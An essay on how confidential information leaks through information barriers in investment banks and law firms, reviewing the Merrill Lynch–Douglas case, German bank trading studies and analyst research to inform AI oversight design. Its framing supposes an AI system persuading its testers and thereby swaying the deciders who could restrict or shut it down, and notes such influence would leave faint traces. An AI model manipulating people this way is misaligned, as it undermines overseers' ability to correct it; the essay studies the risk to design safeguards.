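# Leakage through information barriers in investment banks and law firms, and what it predicts for AI oversight

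## What information barriers are and why AI oversight might use them

Some employees of organisations that build or test advanced AI systems spend much of their working time talking with those systems, whether to probe them for dangerous abilities, study how they behave, or simply use them. These employees are the interlocutors. Other people, the deciders, have the authority to deploy a system, restrict it, retrain it or shut it down. If an AI system can persuade its interlocutors, would it help to keep them apart from the deciders?

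Banks and law firms have used information barriers for decades. An information barrier is a set of rules, physical separation and monitoring meant to stop information or influence from passing between parts of one organisation. Older texts call it a Chinese wall, after the Great Wall of China. Law firms put a variant called an ethical screen around a lawyer who has a conflict of interest, because courts may otherwise presume that every lawyer in the firm knows what that lawyer knows. Leakage is the passage of information or influence across a barrier built to stop it, whether on purpose or through carelessness.

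Information barriers could help AI oversight because a tester who has talked with a system for weeks may come to trust it, or accept its explanation of why a worrying result was harmless. A barrier would pass the tester's measurements to the decision-makers and hold back the rest. Finance is a good place to look for evidence of whether organisations can do this, because the people on either side of a bank's barrier often stand to make a lot of money by breaching it.

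### Two clients, one firm

Firms use information barriers because they can owe conflicting duties to different people. *The Multi-Service Securities Firm and the Chinese Wall* (Varn, 1984) describes this conflict for American securities firms. A firm must keep the secrets of a company it advises, and must not trade on them or pass them to favoured customers. The secrets at issue are material non-public information, meaning facts not yet public that would matter to an investor's decision. But the firm must also deal fairly with the customers who buy and sell shares through it, which includes telling them whatever it knows that bears on their decision. If the law treats the firm as knowing everything that any of its employees knows, the firm cannot meet all these duties at once.

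*Chinese Wall or Emperor's New Clothes?* (Poser, 1988) opens with a scene from *The Mikado*. Pooh-Bah, who holds several offices of state, advises Ko-Ko as Private Secretary to spend freely on his wedding at the city's expense, but says that as Chancellor of the Exchequer he would have to insist on economy. Ko-Ko then leads him across the stage, where the Chancellor can't hear them, to consult him as Solicitor. This fails because Pooh-Bah is one person. A bank employs thousands of people, so it can at least try to keep what some of them know from the others. The paper lists sixteen conflicts that a single financial group might face. In one, a banker is tempted to tell the trading desk about a client's coming takeover. In another, the lending department finances the target of a hostile bid while colleagues advise the bidder.

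A hypothetical merger shows how an information barrier divides knowledge. Alder, a food company, plans to offer $40 a share for Birch, a dairy company whose shares trade at $28. Alder hires a bank to advise on the bid and lend part of the money.

The private side of the bank is the part that receives clients' confidential information. Its merger advisers know the price and date of the deal, and so do the loan officers who must approve the credit. Suppose the bank already lends to Birch too. Another loan officer then knows from Birch's monthly accounts that it has just lost its largest customer. Alder's advisers would want to know this, so the bank also needs a barrier within the private side.

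The public side deals with the market. A trader there quotes prices in Birch shares, an analyst has published advice to sell them, a broker looks after private customers, and a fund manager in the same group holds two million Birch shares. None of them knows about the bid. A customer who has read the analyst's report asks the broker to sell the 1,000 Birch shares she owns, and he does so at $28. Three weeks later Alder announces its offer, and she is about $12,000 worse off than if she had waited.

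Somebody in the bank could have warned the customer. If her broker had known, he would have had to either betray Alder by warning her or cheat her by staying silent. The barrier spares him this choice by keeping him ignorant, so his advice is honest as far as it goes, but it doesn't protect her. Poser thought this a deep fault, because an effective wall isolates information, while securities regulation depends on full disclosure and on managers being accountable for what their firm does. An AI company would have the same problem, because a decider who hears from the interlocutors only through a form is less informed.

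Varn was more willing to let a barrier excuse the firm, but only where the firm had no marked economic interest against the person complaining. In proprietary trading, where a bank trades with its own money, he thought a firm holding inside information should not trade the shares at all, even if it has a barrier. A company deciding whether to release its own AI system looks closer to the proprietary trader than to the broker.

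### The parts of a barrier

In 1988 Poser described the wall as a metaphor for internal rules and procedures, generally with no physical obstacle behind it. Banks have since built physical barriers. *China Walls* (Lee, Nathan and Wang, 2024) describes the typical arrangement as separate entrances, opaque and soundproof partitions, and the monitoring and recording of what the walled-off staff say and write to others. Firms also need to restrict and monitor access to files. A note on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' briefings, lists practices that American examiners singled out as effective. Some firms could identify which employees had opened confidential electronic material, and some checked key cards and network permissions to confirm that only authorised staff could reach sensitive areas.

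Sacks and Blau (2023), in *Investment Banking Compliance*, a chapter of a practitioners' handbook, count written policies, wall-crossing procedures, a watch list and a restricted list among the minimum elements of an effective barrier. When the bank agrees to advise Alder, its compliance department, the staff who check that the bank keeps to the rules, puts Birch on the watch list. Very few people see that list. Trading in Birch carries on as before while compliance checks the trades for signs that somebody knew of the planned bid. The restricted list circulates on the public side, and staff may not recommend a company on it or trade its shares for the bank. A trader who sees Birch's name appear there can guess why, so the bank has a reason to keep the name off the restricted list until the bid is public.

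The private side sometimes needs help from the public side. Alder's advisers, for example, may want the analyst's opinion on how investors would take an offer of $40. They can get it through a wall-crossing, in which compliance gives permission, records the analyst's name, the time and the reason, and brings her inside the barrier. She then publishes nothing about Birch until the deal is announced or abandoned. This may be the most useful part of information barriers for AI oversight, because it allows contact while keeping a record of who had it.

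Senior managers, risk managers and compliance staff sit above the wall, which means they are allowed to see information from both sides. A bank needs them because a head of risk who could not look at the Alder loan and the trading desk's Birch shares together would not know how much the bank stood to lose. But they cannot forget what they know, and they work with people on both sides. If the head of risk asks the trader why he is holding so few Birch shares this week, the question itself leaks information.

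### How the law came to expect barriers

The American practice goes back to a leak at Merrill Lynch in 1966. Douglas Aircraft, an airliner manufacturer, had hired the firm to manage a sale of bonds convertible into shares, and gave Merrill's underwriters its earnings forecasts. Blair (1970), the hearing examiner in a later case against the investors who received the leaked information, traced the leak in *In the Matter of Investors Management Co., Inc*.

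The earnings forecast for 1966 began at $4 to $4.50 a share, fell to about $3.50 in late April, and fell again to between $2 and $3 around 1 June. Merrill Lynch then had a policy of communication between its underwriters and its research department, under which the head of the West Coast underwriting office gave the figures to the firm's senior aerospace analyst, partly to get his view on whether to go ahead with the bond sale. The analyst agreed to discuss them only with two executives at the firm. He then told his assistant and the head of the department that served institutional investors, who told salesmen and contacts at two outside investment firms.

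The firm's own policy allowed the first step in that chain, and after that the only barrier was one man's promise.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, settled with Merrill Lynch in November 1968. The SEC (1968) said that, before the news was public, informed customers sold or sold short more than 190,000 Douglas shares (selling short means selling borrowed shares, which pays off if the price falls). Over the same days, the firm was buying Douglas stock for other customers without telling them the news. Without admitting the allegations, Merrill Lynch accepted the suspension of two offices, for 21 and 15 days, and the censure of ten people. It also agreed to adopt new procedures against disclosing confidential information, set out in a Statement of Policy. The SEC took this agreement into account but wrote that it could not "determine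 in advance that the Statement of Policy will prove adequate". It also noted that publishing the figures promptly would have been an effective safeguard.

Twenty years later, after a run of insider-trading scandals, the *Insider Trading and Securities Fraud Enforcement Act of 1988* (U.S. Congress, 1988) made the practice a duty. Every registered broker or dealer, and every investment adviser, must write, maintain and enforce rules "reasonably designed" to keep its staff from abusing inside information. A firm that knowingly or recklessly neglects this duty, and so contributes to an employee's violation, risks a penalty of up to $1 million or three times the employee's profit, whichever is greater. The phrase "reasonably designed" sets a standard for how a firm builds and runs its barrier, but not a permitted rate of leakage, for which Congress had no figure.

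In 2012 the SEC's staff reported on how firms were carrying out the duty. According to Pinedo (2012), in *Good Walls, Better Compliance*, the SEC, the New York Stock Exchange and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, had examined nineteen broker-dealers, including six of the largest. The SEC (2012) reported a mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Among the concerns, the law firm Proskauer first listed a significant amount of interaction between groups that held inside information and other groups inside and outside the broker-dealer. Information had leaked by much the same route in the Douglas case 46 years earlier.

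Poser had distinguished two purposes of a wall, which are to prevent misuse and to give the firm a defence when someone accuses it of misuse. The American duty of 1988 serves the first purpose. European law provides the defence in Article 9 of the Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). As adopted, the article provides that possession of inside information does not by itself make a bank's trade insider dealing if two conditions are met. The bank's procedures must "effectively ensure" that neither the person who decided on the trade nor anyone who may have influenced that decision had the information. The bank must also not have encouraged, induced or otherwise influenced the person who traded. Even then, the authorities may find an infringement if they establish an illegitimate reason for the trade.

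The European test's wording about influence applies to AI better than anything in the American statute. Under that test, a barrier can fail even if no information is passed on, because it is enough that someone who holds the secret influenced the trader. In an AI company, the barrier would fail if a decision-maker who had never communicated with the system took advice from a manager who talks with it daily.

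Poser objected to defences of this kind when Britain introduced them in 1986. He granted that walls were sometimes useful, but he thought the evidence that they stopped information was too weak to justify a legal defence, and he suspected that at some firms the wall was "nothing but a convenient fiction aimed at avoiding liability". The European drafters answered part of this objection by requiring procedures to work, not just exist, but someone then has to check whether they do.

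### Why leakage is hard to measure

Nobody keeps a count of leaks. The person who leaks information and the person who receives it both have reasons to keep quiet, and often no one else is present. Lee and colleagues describe this kind of sharing as private and plausibly deniable. They add that leaks within a banking group lack the usual plaintiff. When a dealer tips off a fund with the same owner, the group as a whole gains and neither party will sue the other. Outsiders who trade with the fund may lose money, but they have no way of knowing why.

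Testimony is of limited help. The Douglas hearing opened about two and a half years after the events, and Blair noted that the decisive week was harder to reconstruct than the earlier ones because witnesses repeatedly could not recall the dates and details of their conversations. He had to settle the sequence on the weight of the evidence. Congress seems to have understood the difficulty, since the 1988 Act allows the SEC to pay informants up to a tenth of any penalty their information leads to.

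Prosecution counts have a different defect, because they depend on how hard the authorities look. A decade with few prosecutions may mean that the barriers held or that investigators did little. Regulators can also punish a firm for a deficient barrier without any evidence that someone misused information, as Lee and colleagues point out, so a fine does not prove a leak.

That leaves trades, which are plentiful and which researchers can compare. Suppose the fund manager in Alder's bank bought another 300,000 Birch shares in the week before the bid. A colleague may have tipped her off, but she may equally have read the same newspaper as everyone else, heard something from a dealer at another bank, or bought the same data as the people who were trading ahead of her. Researchers usually compare her with a manager who has no tie to the bank, and check that the two traded alike before the secret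 existed. Even a careful comparison misses some leaks. If a manager planned to sell her Birch shares but kept them because of a tip, there is no trade to find.

Leaks through an AI barrier would leave even fainter traces, because they would involve no suspicious purchase. If the system swayed a decision-maker through a colleague, the decision-maker would approve a release and give reasons that someone the system hadn't swayed might also have given.

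Even researchers with trading data disagree about whether information barriers leak. Lee and colleagues cite eight earlier papers that found evidence of breaches in various settings, and one that looked for breaches between trading desks and investment bankers and found none. The samples in all nine papers end by 2013, before many of the stricter rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis had taken full effect.

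## Loan information that reached traders and analysts in universal banks

A universal bank lends to companies and also trades in shares and other securities. Germany has long let banks do both, and German companies traditionally stay close to one main lender, their *Hausbank*. The Hausbank's loan officers know things about the company that its shareholders don't. German law requires banks to obtain financial information before lending, and loan contracts commonly require the borrower to report material changes in its business. A company planning a takeover often asks its bank for the money first. The bank's traders may be dealing in that company's shares at the same time, and an information barrier separates them from the loan officers.

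The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated lending from the securities business in the United States, largely out of concern about conflicts of interest. Congress repealed the separation in 1999, but after the 2008 financial crisis the Volcker Rule banned proprietary trading by banks with insured deposits. In 2012 a group of experts proposed a similar ban for the European Union. The member states could not agree on it, and the EU relied on information barriers instead.

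Germany then acted alone, passing the Bank Separation Act in August 2013 and giving banks until July 2016 to comply. The Act applies to a bank whose trading activities exceed €100 billion in a year, or a fifth of its total assets and amount to at least €90 billion in the preceding three years. Such a bank may trade for itself only through a subsidiary that is legally, organisationally and financially separate. But the Act exempts trading connected with hedging, and it requires the group to run risk management centrally, so risk managers stay above the wall.

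In *Know Your Customer* (2023), a working paper last revised in July 2026, Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber tested whether the German barriers held. The Act seems to have changed little. The banks they studied traded €788 billion of German shares on their own books in 2015 and €636 billion in 2017, the first full year under the Act, but that was still more than the €511 billion they traded in 2013. The signs of leakage were similar before and after the Act.

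### Joining two sets of records

The credit register of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, lists every loan above €1.5 million (€1 million from 2015), with the lender, the borrower and the amount. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, received a report of every trade by every bank with a German licence, on exchanges and in private deals. Because the two sets of records belonged to different agencies, no supervisor had combined them. Haselmann and colleagues did so for 2012 to 2017, which gave them about 168 million trades, worth €3.5 trillion, by 47 banks in the shares of 618 companies. They compared these trades with 39,994 corporate events, such as profit announcements, forecasts, dividend changes and mergers.

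A bank counts as a company's relationship bank if it is the company's largest lender or provides at least 25% of its loans in the quarter before the event. Of the 47 banks, 28 were relationship banks for at least one company, and the five largest banks held 83% of the relationships. Leaving out any single bank does not change the results.

For each event, the researchers added up what each bank had bought and sold for its own account in the fourteen days before the news. They then compared the trades of the company's main lender with other banks' trades in the same share before the same news. They also compared the lender's trades in that company with its trades in companies in the same industry to which it did not lend.

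Unscheduled events are the most useful for detecting leaks. Every competent trading desk prepares for annual results because the company sets the date in advance, but a profit warning or a special dividend comes without notice. If a bank regularly trades in the right direction before such news about its borrowers, skill is a less plausible explanation.

### Six points better than a coin

Haselmann and colleagues define a suspicious trade as one in which a bank buys before good news or sells before bad news and reverses the trade afterwards. A trader with no information who tossed a coin for each decision would do this a quarter of the time, because he has one chance in two of getting each half right. Across all banks and events, 25.7% of the cases in which a bank traded before and after the news were suspicious trades, barely more than chance would produce.

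At unscheduled events that moved the share price by more than 2% relative to the market, banks without a lending relationship scored 25.8%, and banks with one scored 6.2 percentage points higher, at about 32%.

The barrier could have held most of the time and still left an edge of this size. If tipped traders always got both halves of the trade right, and untipped traders did no better than those at other banks, about one in twelve of these trades would have to be tipped to produce that edge. The true share would be higher if tipped traders sometimes kept their shares after the news. The average also includes events the lender knew nothing about in advance.

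The timing is consistent with short-lived private information. Compared with other banks, lenders built up their extra positions mainly in the two weeks before the event, then reversed them almost exactly over the following four weeks. Before that buildup, and more than a month after the news, their trading resembled that of other banks.

The effect also grew with the bank's share of the loans. The researchers measured the difference between a lender's extra buying before good news and before bad news, in basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the company's shares. At large unscheduled events, the difference was 0.31 under their usual definition of a relationship bank. It fell to 0.09 when they counted every lender and rose to 0.45 when they counted only banks that provided at least half of the loans. In mergers, the difference was larger when the borrower was the target or the seller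 than across all merger news.

These are small amounts. For a company worth €2.2 billion, the sample average, 0.31 basis points is about €69,000 of shares, though that figure is an average that includes the many cases in which a bank did not trade. Lenders earned roughly €400,000 more per quarter on each borrower's shares than on the shares of a company they did not lend to. This estimate covers 2014 to 2017 and the 33 banks whose holdings could be traced. Comparing the same bank and company with and without the loan doubles the estimate to about €800,000, but the larger estimate is not statistically significant.

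A relationship bank had eleven such borrowers on average, so the lower figure comes to about €4.4 million a quarter. In the worst quarters, a bank could lose more than €580 million on its own trading, so a manager looking at the desk's results would have had little chance of seeing the leak. The supervisors could have detected it only by combining their records.

In conference slides, Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2025) describe a bank that bought a large position in a company six to seven days before the company announced its earnings. The shares rose by about 5% relative to the market, and the bank sold down its holding for a profit of around €5 million. The bank was the company's main lender and had recently granted it a large loan. They add that the bank may simply have had expertise, and a single trade can't settle whether it used information from its lending.

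### Expertise as a rival explanation

A bank that has lent to carmakers for decades probably employs people who understand the industry, so its traders could do well in its borrowers' shares without anyone breaching a barrier. Comparing each lender's trades with its own trades in the same industry partly controls for this expertise, as does focusing on unscheduled news. Expertise should help most when traders can prepare, but for price moves of the same size, the lenders' advantage was much larger at unscheduled events than at scheduled earnings announcements.

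If a bank's trading advantage came from expertise about a company, it should persist after the company repays its loan. Haselmann and colleagues therefore compared the same bank's trading in the same company during the lending relationship and outside it. During the relationship, the gap between the bank's buying before good news and before bad news was about 0.27 basis points at large unscheduled events. The gap was indistinguishable from zero outside the relationship, and also in the period after a loan ended.

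According to the paper, this test and the next one "all but rule out" expertise. The evidence from after the loan is a little weaker than that. The estimate for that period is 0.03, but its margin of error reaches about 0.28, so the data are compatible with a bank keeping its whole edge for a while. The estimate for all periods without a loan is more precise and excludes an edge as large as the lender's.

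New loans give further evidence, because a borrower has to show a bank its finances before the bank lends it more. In the quarter after a bank had greatly increased its lending to a company, the gap was 0.85 basis points, compared with 0.24 in the other quarters of the same relationship. The difference was not significant for small new loans (€2 million or more), perhaps because loan officers learn little from them.

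One test looks at companies to which the bank does not lend. Suppose Alder's main lender knows about Alder's bid for Birch but has no business with Birch. If news of the bid leaks to the lender's traders, and they have no other special insight into Birch, they should do well in Birch shares only around the bid. The researchers searched for news that involved two listed companies, only one of which borrowed from the bank. About three quarters of these events were mergers and acquisitions, and the rest were mostly alliances and legal disputes.

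The bank's chance of a well-timed round trip in the other company's shares rose by about 20 percentage points around the shared event, but did not rise around that company's other news. The 20-point estimate is based on only 742 observations, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 5 to 35 points, but it is hard to explain by knowledge of the other company. Traders who understood Alder very well might have guessed that it would bid for Birch, but to explain the result, they would have to be far better at guessing while the loan was running than at other times.

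Another innocent explanation is that the banks were trading for customers. A company's managers or large shareholders might place their orders through its main bank, which would then hold well-timed positions without anyone inside it having leaked anything. The researchers checked this by separating the kinds of trade and found that the lenders' edge came from trades the banks had marked as proprietary. Clients' trades and the banks' market-making (buying and selling to serve customers) showed no significant pattern. Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu may have found little sign of leakage at investment banks that advised on deals because they looked at clients' trades and market-making. Lee and colleagues also reached a contrary result, but they studied currency dealers and their affiliated funds.

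### How the information could have crossed

The simplest route is a private conversation between a loan officer and a trader. Staff from the private and public sides attend some of the same meetings, which gives them chances to talk. Haselmann and colleagues point out that much of the contact the SEC's examiners found in 2012 was informal and undocumented. The examiners thought this could make even an intentional disclosure hard to trace. At some firms, senior executives above the wall received inside information, and nobody monitored or restricted how they used it.

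Information can also pass through the bank's central risk management, without anyone discussing the company. Banking rules require a large bank to measure its risks across the whole institution, and the German version, a set of minimum requirements known as MaRisk, is explicit about this. The lending side estimates how likely each borrower is to default, and risk managers use those estimates in setting limits for the whole bank, including the trading desk. The rules that protect the bank from collapse therefore require people to pool information that the market-abuse rules are meant to keep apart.

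Suppose a trader at Alder's bank has sold short 200,000 Birch shares at $28. The bid at $40 will cost the bank $2.4 million. The head of risk sees both the trader's position and the loan that will pay for the bid. If she does nothing, the bank takes a loss she foresaw. If she cuts his limit for Birch, he must buy back shares before the announcement, and he may guess why. Even if he doesn't, her knowledge of the bid will have led him to buy before the price rises.

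The European defence, read literally, would seem to fail in this case. A manager at an AI company who reads the interlocutors' full accounts could have the same effect just by setting the deciders' agenda. If she brings forward the review of one model, the deciders can guess that something is wrong, even if she keeps the reason secret.

The researchers had no data on limits, so they looked at what each bank held fifteen days before an unscheduled event. If risk managers were stepping in, lenders should have closed positions that the coming news would hurt. Before large good news, lenders that had sold a borrower's shares short bought an extra 0.81 basis points of its shares. Lenders that already owned shares bought an extra 0.16, and those with no position bought 0.04. Before bad news, lenders that owned shares sold an extra 0.25 basis points, while those that owned none hardly traded.

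Lowered limits would produce this pattern, but a tip would produce roughly the same one, since a trader who hears that bad news is coming will sell his own shares before he considers selling short. Lowered limits also can't explain why lenders that already owned shares bought more of them before good news. Some of the information probably passed in conversation, and the risk-management route may have added to it.

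The 2025 slides stated flatly that risk management is a source of the flows, and reported that the effect was concentrated among borrowers about whom a bank's risk managers held the most information. The 2026 version doesn't include that test. It calls risk management a plausible and institutionally important route, but says that the findings do not prove it.

### Signs of concealment

Haselmann and colleagues found that traders dealt differently in the shares of their banks' borrowers, in ways that would make the trades harder to notice. Traders would have had little reason to do this if they had no inside information, or had it only through an innocent change of limits.

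For positions of a given size, the lenders' edge in suspicious trades was 10 to 13 percentage points larger where the bank had built the position through many trades. The same bank changed how it traded the same company's shares when a lending relationship began or ended. This is the strongest sign, because a trading desk's habits would not start and stop with the loan. However, a trader with good information might split his order anyway, to avoid pushing up the price. The splitting would still be a sign of inside information, but it wouldn't show that he was hiding from BaFin.

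The lenders' edge also depended on the size of the news. It was clear when the share price moved by between 2% and 10%, and absent for smaller or larger moves. Nearly all the insider-trading prosecutions that the supervisor, BaFin, described in its annual reports for 2012 to 2017 concerned moves above 10%, where these banks showed no edge.

Traders may have left the biggest news alone because they knew that trading on it would attract attention. Compliance staff can produce the same pattern. A bank that expects a disastrous profit warning from a borrower has good reason to put the company on its restricted list, which stops the traders. If so, barriers work best for the most serious secrets and leak the moderately serious ones. The trading data are not enough to separate the two explanations.

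The last sign is that other dealers gave lenders worse prices when the dealers knew who they were trading with, apparently because they suspected that a company's main lender knew something. Both parties know each other's identity in a private, or over-the-counter, deal, but not on an exchange. The researchers matched each lender's trade in a borrower's shares with the last trade in the same share by a bank that was not a relationship bank, typically twelve seconds earlier. In private deals, relationship banks paid about one cent more per share when buying, and received about one cent less when selling, than they would have on an exchange. That is more than a fifth of the usual gap between the buying and selling price. Lenders in turn did more of their buying on exchanges before large good news, but they showed no such preference before bad news.

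Together, these patterns make it likely that some people knew they were trading on information they should not have had, but they can't show who. The analysis is by bank, so it can't distinguish a single trader hiding from his own compliance department from a desk that habitually traded this way or managers who chose not to ask. An order to close a position because a limit was lowered may also involve no bad intent.

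### Analysts at the lending bank

Massa and Rehman found that mutual funds traded profitably in companies that borrowed from an affiliated bank. Research analysts can also use a borrower's confidential information, and anyone can check their published forecasts against the results. In *Do Bank-Affiliated Analysts Benefit from Lending Relationships?*, Chen and Martin (2011) asked whether an analyst's earnings forecasts for a company improve after the company borrows from the analyst's employer.

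They studied syndicated loans in the United States, in which several banks lend together to one company. They compared an analyst's forecasts for a borrower with the same analyst's forecasts for companies that had not borrowed from the analyst's bank, and with forecasts for the same borrower by analysts at firms without a lending bank. According to a summary from Washington University in St. Louis, where Martin worked, the bank's own analysts became more accurate after the loan, by about 17% of the average forecast error.

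Analysts had an advantage only when their bank was the lead arranger of the loan, the bank that negotiates the terms and usually deals with the borrower on behalf of the other lenders. This matches the German finding that the advantage grows with the bank's share of the loans, and it suggests that the leaked information came from close dealings with the borrower. General skill among bank analysts is a less likely explanation, because analysts at banks that only contributed money would have had that skill too.

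Two other findings make it less likely that the improvement came from borrowers speaking directly to analysts. A company that has just taken a large loan may be more forthcoming with an analyst at the bank that arranged it, and that information would not have to cross the barrier. First, the gains were concentrated among borrowers with bad news or high credit risk, and among loans with financial covenants, which are promises to keep measures such as debt within set limits. Managers have little reason to volunteer bad news to an analyst, but a covenant gives the lender a reason to ask for the figures. Second, the gains were larger for small companies and for those on which analysts disagreed most, where private information is worth more.

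Chen and Martin and the researchers in Germany all inferred the leak from how people on the public side later acted, and from their better performance when their bank held the loan. Neither group observed a message crossing a barrier. In the university's summary, Martin said that the pattern was convincing evidence that information had "somehow leaked out or was shared with the equity analysts". Because the evidence doesn't show how the information crossed, it can't establish whether repairing the barrier requires separating the staff further, watching their messages, or changing what the people above the wall may do.

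*Banking Relationships and Sell-Side Research* (Ergungor, Madureira and colleagues, 2011) also found that analysts at lending banks forecast earnings more accurately than others, but only after the loan. Their share recommendations and long-term growth forecasts were too optimistic both before and after it. Ergungor and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have wanted to promote their bank's client. The client's results would soon expose a mistake in an earnings forecast, but nobody could check the optimistic judgments for years. A company that lets its AI testers pass on measurements but not opinions would be relying on a similar distinction.

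## Personal ties as a route for confidential deal information

The studies of German banks and American analysts could not show who had told whom. Other researchers have looked for the relationships behind the leaks. Some measure how close two organisations or sets of managers are, by distance, shared business or shared schooling, and check whether trades are better timed when ties are closer. Others read court papers, in which investigators have already traced the tip from person to person.

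### Funds close to their own bank

Many banking groups own a fund manager that invests savers' money through mutual funds and is separated from the group's loan officers by an information barrier. Massa and Rehman (2008), in *Information flows within financial conglomerates*, compared how these affiliated funds and unaffiliated funds treated companies that had borrowed from the group's bank.

After the loan, the affiliated funds increased their stakes in the borrowers by far more than other funds did. The borrowers' shares then beat the funds' other holdings in the same industry, and other shares with similar characteristics, by up to 1.6% a month, which would compound to about 21% over a year. The funds also raised their stakes in borrowers whose shares later did unusually well and cut them in borrowers whose shares later did badly.

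The selling matters because a fund may also buy a borrower's shares for another reason, which is that its group wants to please the client and may press its fund managers to support the share price. Swedroe, in *Conflicts Of Interest In Banks*, summarises a study by Ferreira, Matos and Pires, who found that bank-affiliated funds tend to do worse than others, as one would expect if they were doing favours for the lending side. Among American funds, for which information barriers are compulsory, the shortfall was smaller and had no relation to measures of conflict with the lending business. But a manager who is supporting a client's share price has no reason to sell before bad news, so the pattern that Massa and Rehman found looks more like the use of inside information than a favour to the client. The two findings are compatible, since a fund can do well on its bank's borrowers and still do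 badly overall. The buying was most common in young, small and poorly performing fund families, whose managers probably had the most to gain from a tip.

The behaviour was also largely confined to funds located near the lending bank, so Massa and Rehman infer that the information travelled through informal channels such as personal acquaintance. A shared database or central risk report reaches a distant office as easily as a near one, but people are more likely to know those who work nearby.

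Distance is only a proxy for acquaintance. A fund in the bank's city is often near the bank's borrowers too, so its manager may hear local news about them without any leak from the bank. *Information networks* (Ahern, 2017) offers better support for the proxy. It studied tips that American authorities had traced and found a median distance of 26 miles between tipper and recipient, which Ahern takes as a reason to trust distance as a proxy. The figure does show that tips tend to pass between people who live near each other, but so does most conversation, and it doesn't measure how many close neighbours passed on nothing. Ahern also found no significant difference in median distance between relatives, friends and business contacts, so a fund's distance from its bank doesn't show what kind of relationship carried the news.

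### A bank's funds and the takeovers it advises on

A bank advising on a takeover knows that somebody is about to offer a high price for the target. This information is very valuable for a few weeks, because the target's shares rise by about 20% on average on the day the news comes out.

Mooney (2020), in *Pre-announcement merger trading by investment bank-affiliated mutual funds*, asked whether a bank's own funds buy shares in targets that the bank is advising. According to his university's release, carried by Newswise, he examined 3,846 mergers and 10,803 mutual funds. Before the announcement, funds bought shares in over 22% of the targets that their affiliated investment bank advised, compared with 2% of the targets whose advisers had no affiliation with them.

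The gap is wide, but the timing of the purchases is uncertain, because researchers see a mutual fund's holdings only when the fund reports them, typically once a quarter. Suppose that Birch, from the earlier example, hires its own bank in May, and Alder announces its bid on 10 July. A fund manager in the same corporate group as Birch's bank reports no Birch shares at the end of March and 300,000 at the end of June. She may have bought them in June on a tip, or in April, before Birch hired the bank.

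The two sets of targets may also differ. A group with a large investment bank probably advises large companies, and more funds already hold shares in large companies. Mooney reports that his results hold after controlling for sample selection. He also found that when a merger failed, affiliated funds were more likely than others to have sold their shares in the target before the deal collapsed, and so avoided the fall in the price. A preference for large companies is a less likely explanation for these sales. The bid was already public by then, but the adviser knew it was in trouble and the market didn't.

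The affiliated funds were also trading in the opposite direction from mutual funds as a whole. Fich, Lantushenko and Sialm found in *Institutional Trading Around M&A Announcements* that mutual funds overall cut their holdings in future takeover targets by 3.0% in the quarter before the announcement, while hedge funds raised theirs by 7.2%.

Earlier work on the clients of advising banks had given mixed results. *Institutional Trading around M&A Announcements* (2019), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that two teams found profitable early buying by investors with ties to the target's adviser, but that Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu found little. When asked in an interview for Thomas Jefferson University's *Confidential Information* whether he had found a smoking gun, Mooney replied, "I'm hesitant to call it smoking, or even a gun."

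### Advisers who gain from a leak

In a takeover, the target's adviser may have a reason to leak the deal, although designers of information barriers usually assume that the organisation wants its secrets kept. If Birch's shares rise from $28 to $31 before the announcement, Alder's $40 bid is a 29% premium over the market price instead of 43%, and Birch's board can more easily hold out for a higher offer. Alder's adviser has the opposite interest, since a rise in Birch's price makes the deal more expensive for its client.

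Bittner, Fecht and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Communication Among Banks*, tested whether leaks follow these interests. Like Haselmann and colleagues, they used the trade reports that banks file with the German supervisor, but they looked at leakage between banks. They studied the trades that 37 German banks made on their own account around 3,052 takeovers in 53 countries from 2010 to 2016. They measured how close a trading bank was to an adviser by the number of syndicated loans the two had made together in the previous year, as a share of all the adviser's syndicated loans.

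Banks with close ties to the target's adviser began to buy more of the target's shares about three weeks before the announcement. Bittner and colleagues estimate that a bank one standard deviation closer to the adviser bought 54% more of the target's shares over the 30 days before the announcement and was 2.6 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer on a given day. Ties to the acquirer's adviser made no detectable difference, and neither kind of tie led banks to buy the acquirer's shares, which rise by only about 1% on the announcement. The advisers did not buy the target's shares themselves.

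The trading banks may have learned of the bid legitimately, through a request to help finance it, and the news may then have leaked inside each bank. But in that case ties to the acquirer's adviser should have mattered most, since the acquirer is the one raising money. Industry expertise is another possible explanation, because a bank that knows an industry well might also know its deal advisers. But the effect grew when the researchers compared a bank's purchases only with its own trades in the same industry on the same day. It also grew when they compared periods when the same bank and adviser lent together more with periods when the two lent together less, which rules out any fixed feature of the relationship as the explanation.

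The researchers also found that the trading bank's importance to the adviser's loan business explained the purchases better than the adviser's importance to the trading bank. This is what one would expect if advisers were rewarding banks whose goodwill they depended on. Buying by closely tied banks was associated with a higher price for the target and no greater risk that the deal would fail.

All of this is inferred from trades. The ties in the study are between banks, and the data do not show who talked, or whether anyone did. Bittner and colleagues do not say which departments were involved. If only the loan bankers at the two banks talked to each other, the news would have had to cross two barriers, from deal advisers to lenders in the first bank and from lenders to traders in the second. If a deal adviser called a trader at the other bank directly, the news would have crossed no internal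 barrier at either bank.

### Directors' acquaintances

The target's own directors and senior managers also know about the bid. The SEC alleged in 2012 that a former director of Mercer Insurance Group had told a business associate about talks to sell the company. The associate told his golfing partner, and the two made more than $83,000. In 2014, the SEC alleged that a senior vice president at Eastern Bank had told a fellow golfer at a country club that his bank planned to buy another.

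Hasan, Tong and Yan (2017), in *Social Connections and Information Leakage*, examined whether such cases are unusual. They scored 377 listed takeover targets from 1999 to 2010 by how many other companies their executives and directors had links to. Two people counted as linked if they had taken the same kind of degree at the same school within a year of each other, had worked for the same company, or belonged to the same club, charity or other non-profit body. For charities and similar bodies, both had to hold a position such as trustee.

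In the three weeks ending two days before the announcement, shares in the best-connected fifth of targets rose 4.24 percentage points more than shares in the least-connected fifth, after adjusting for market movements. The result held when the researchers controlled for company size and past returns, and when they excluded every deal in which the authorities had charged somebody. Over four weeks the gap was 2.05 points and not statistically significant, though regressions using all the targets still showed an effect.

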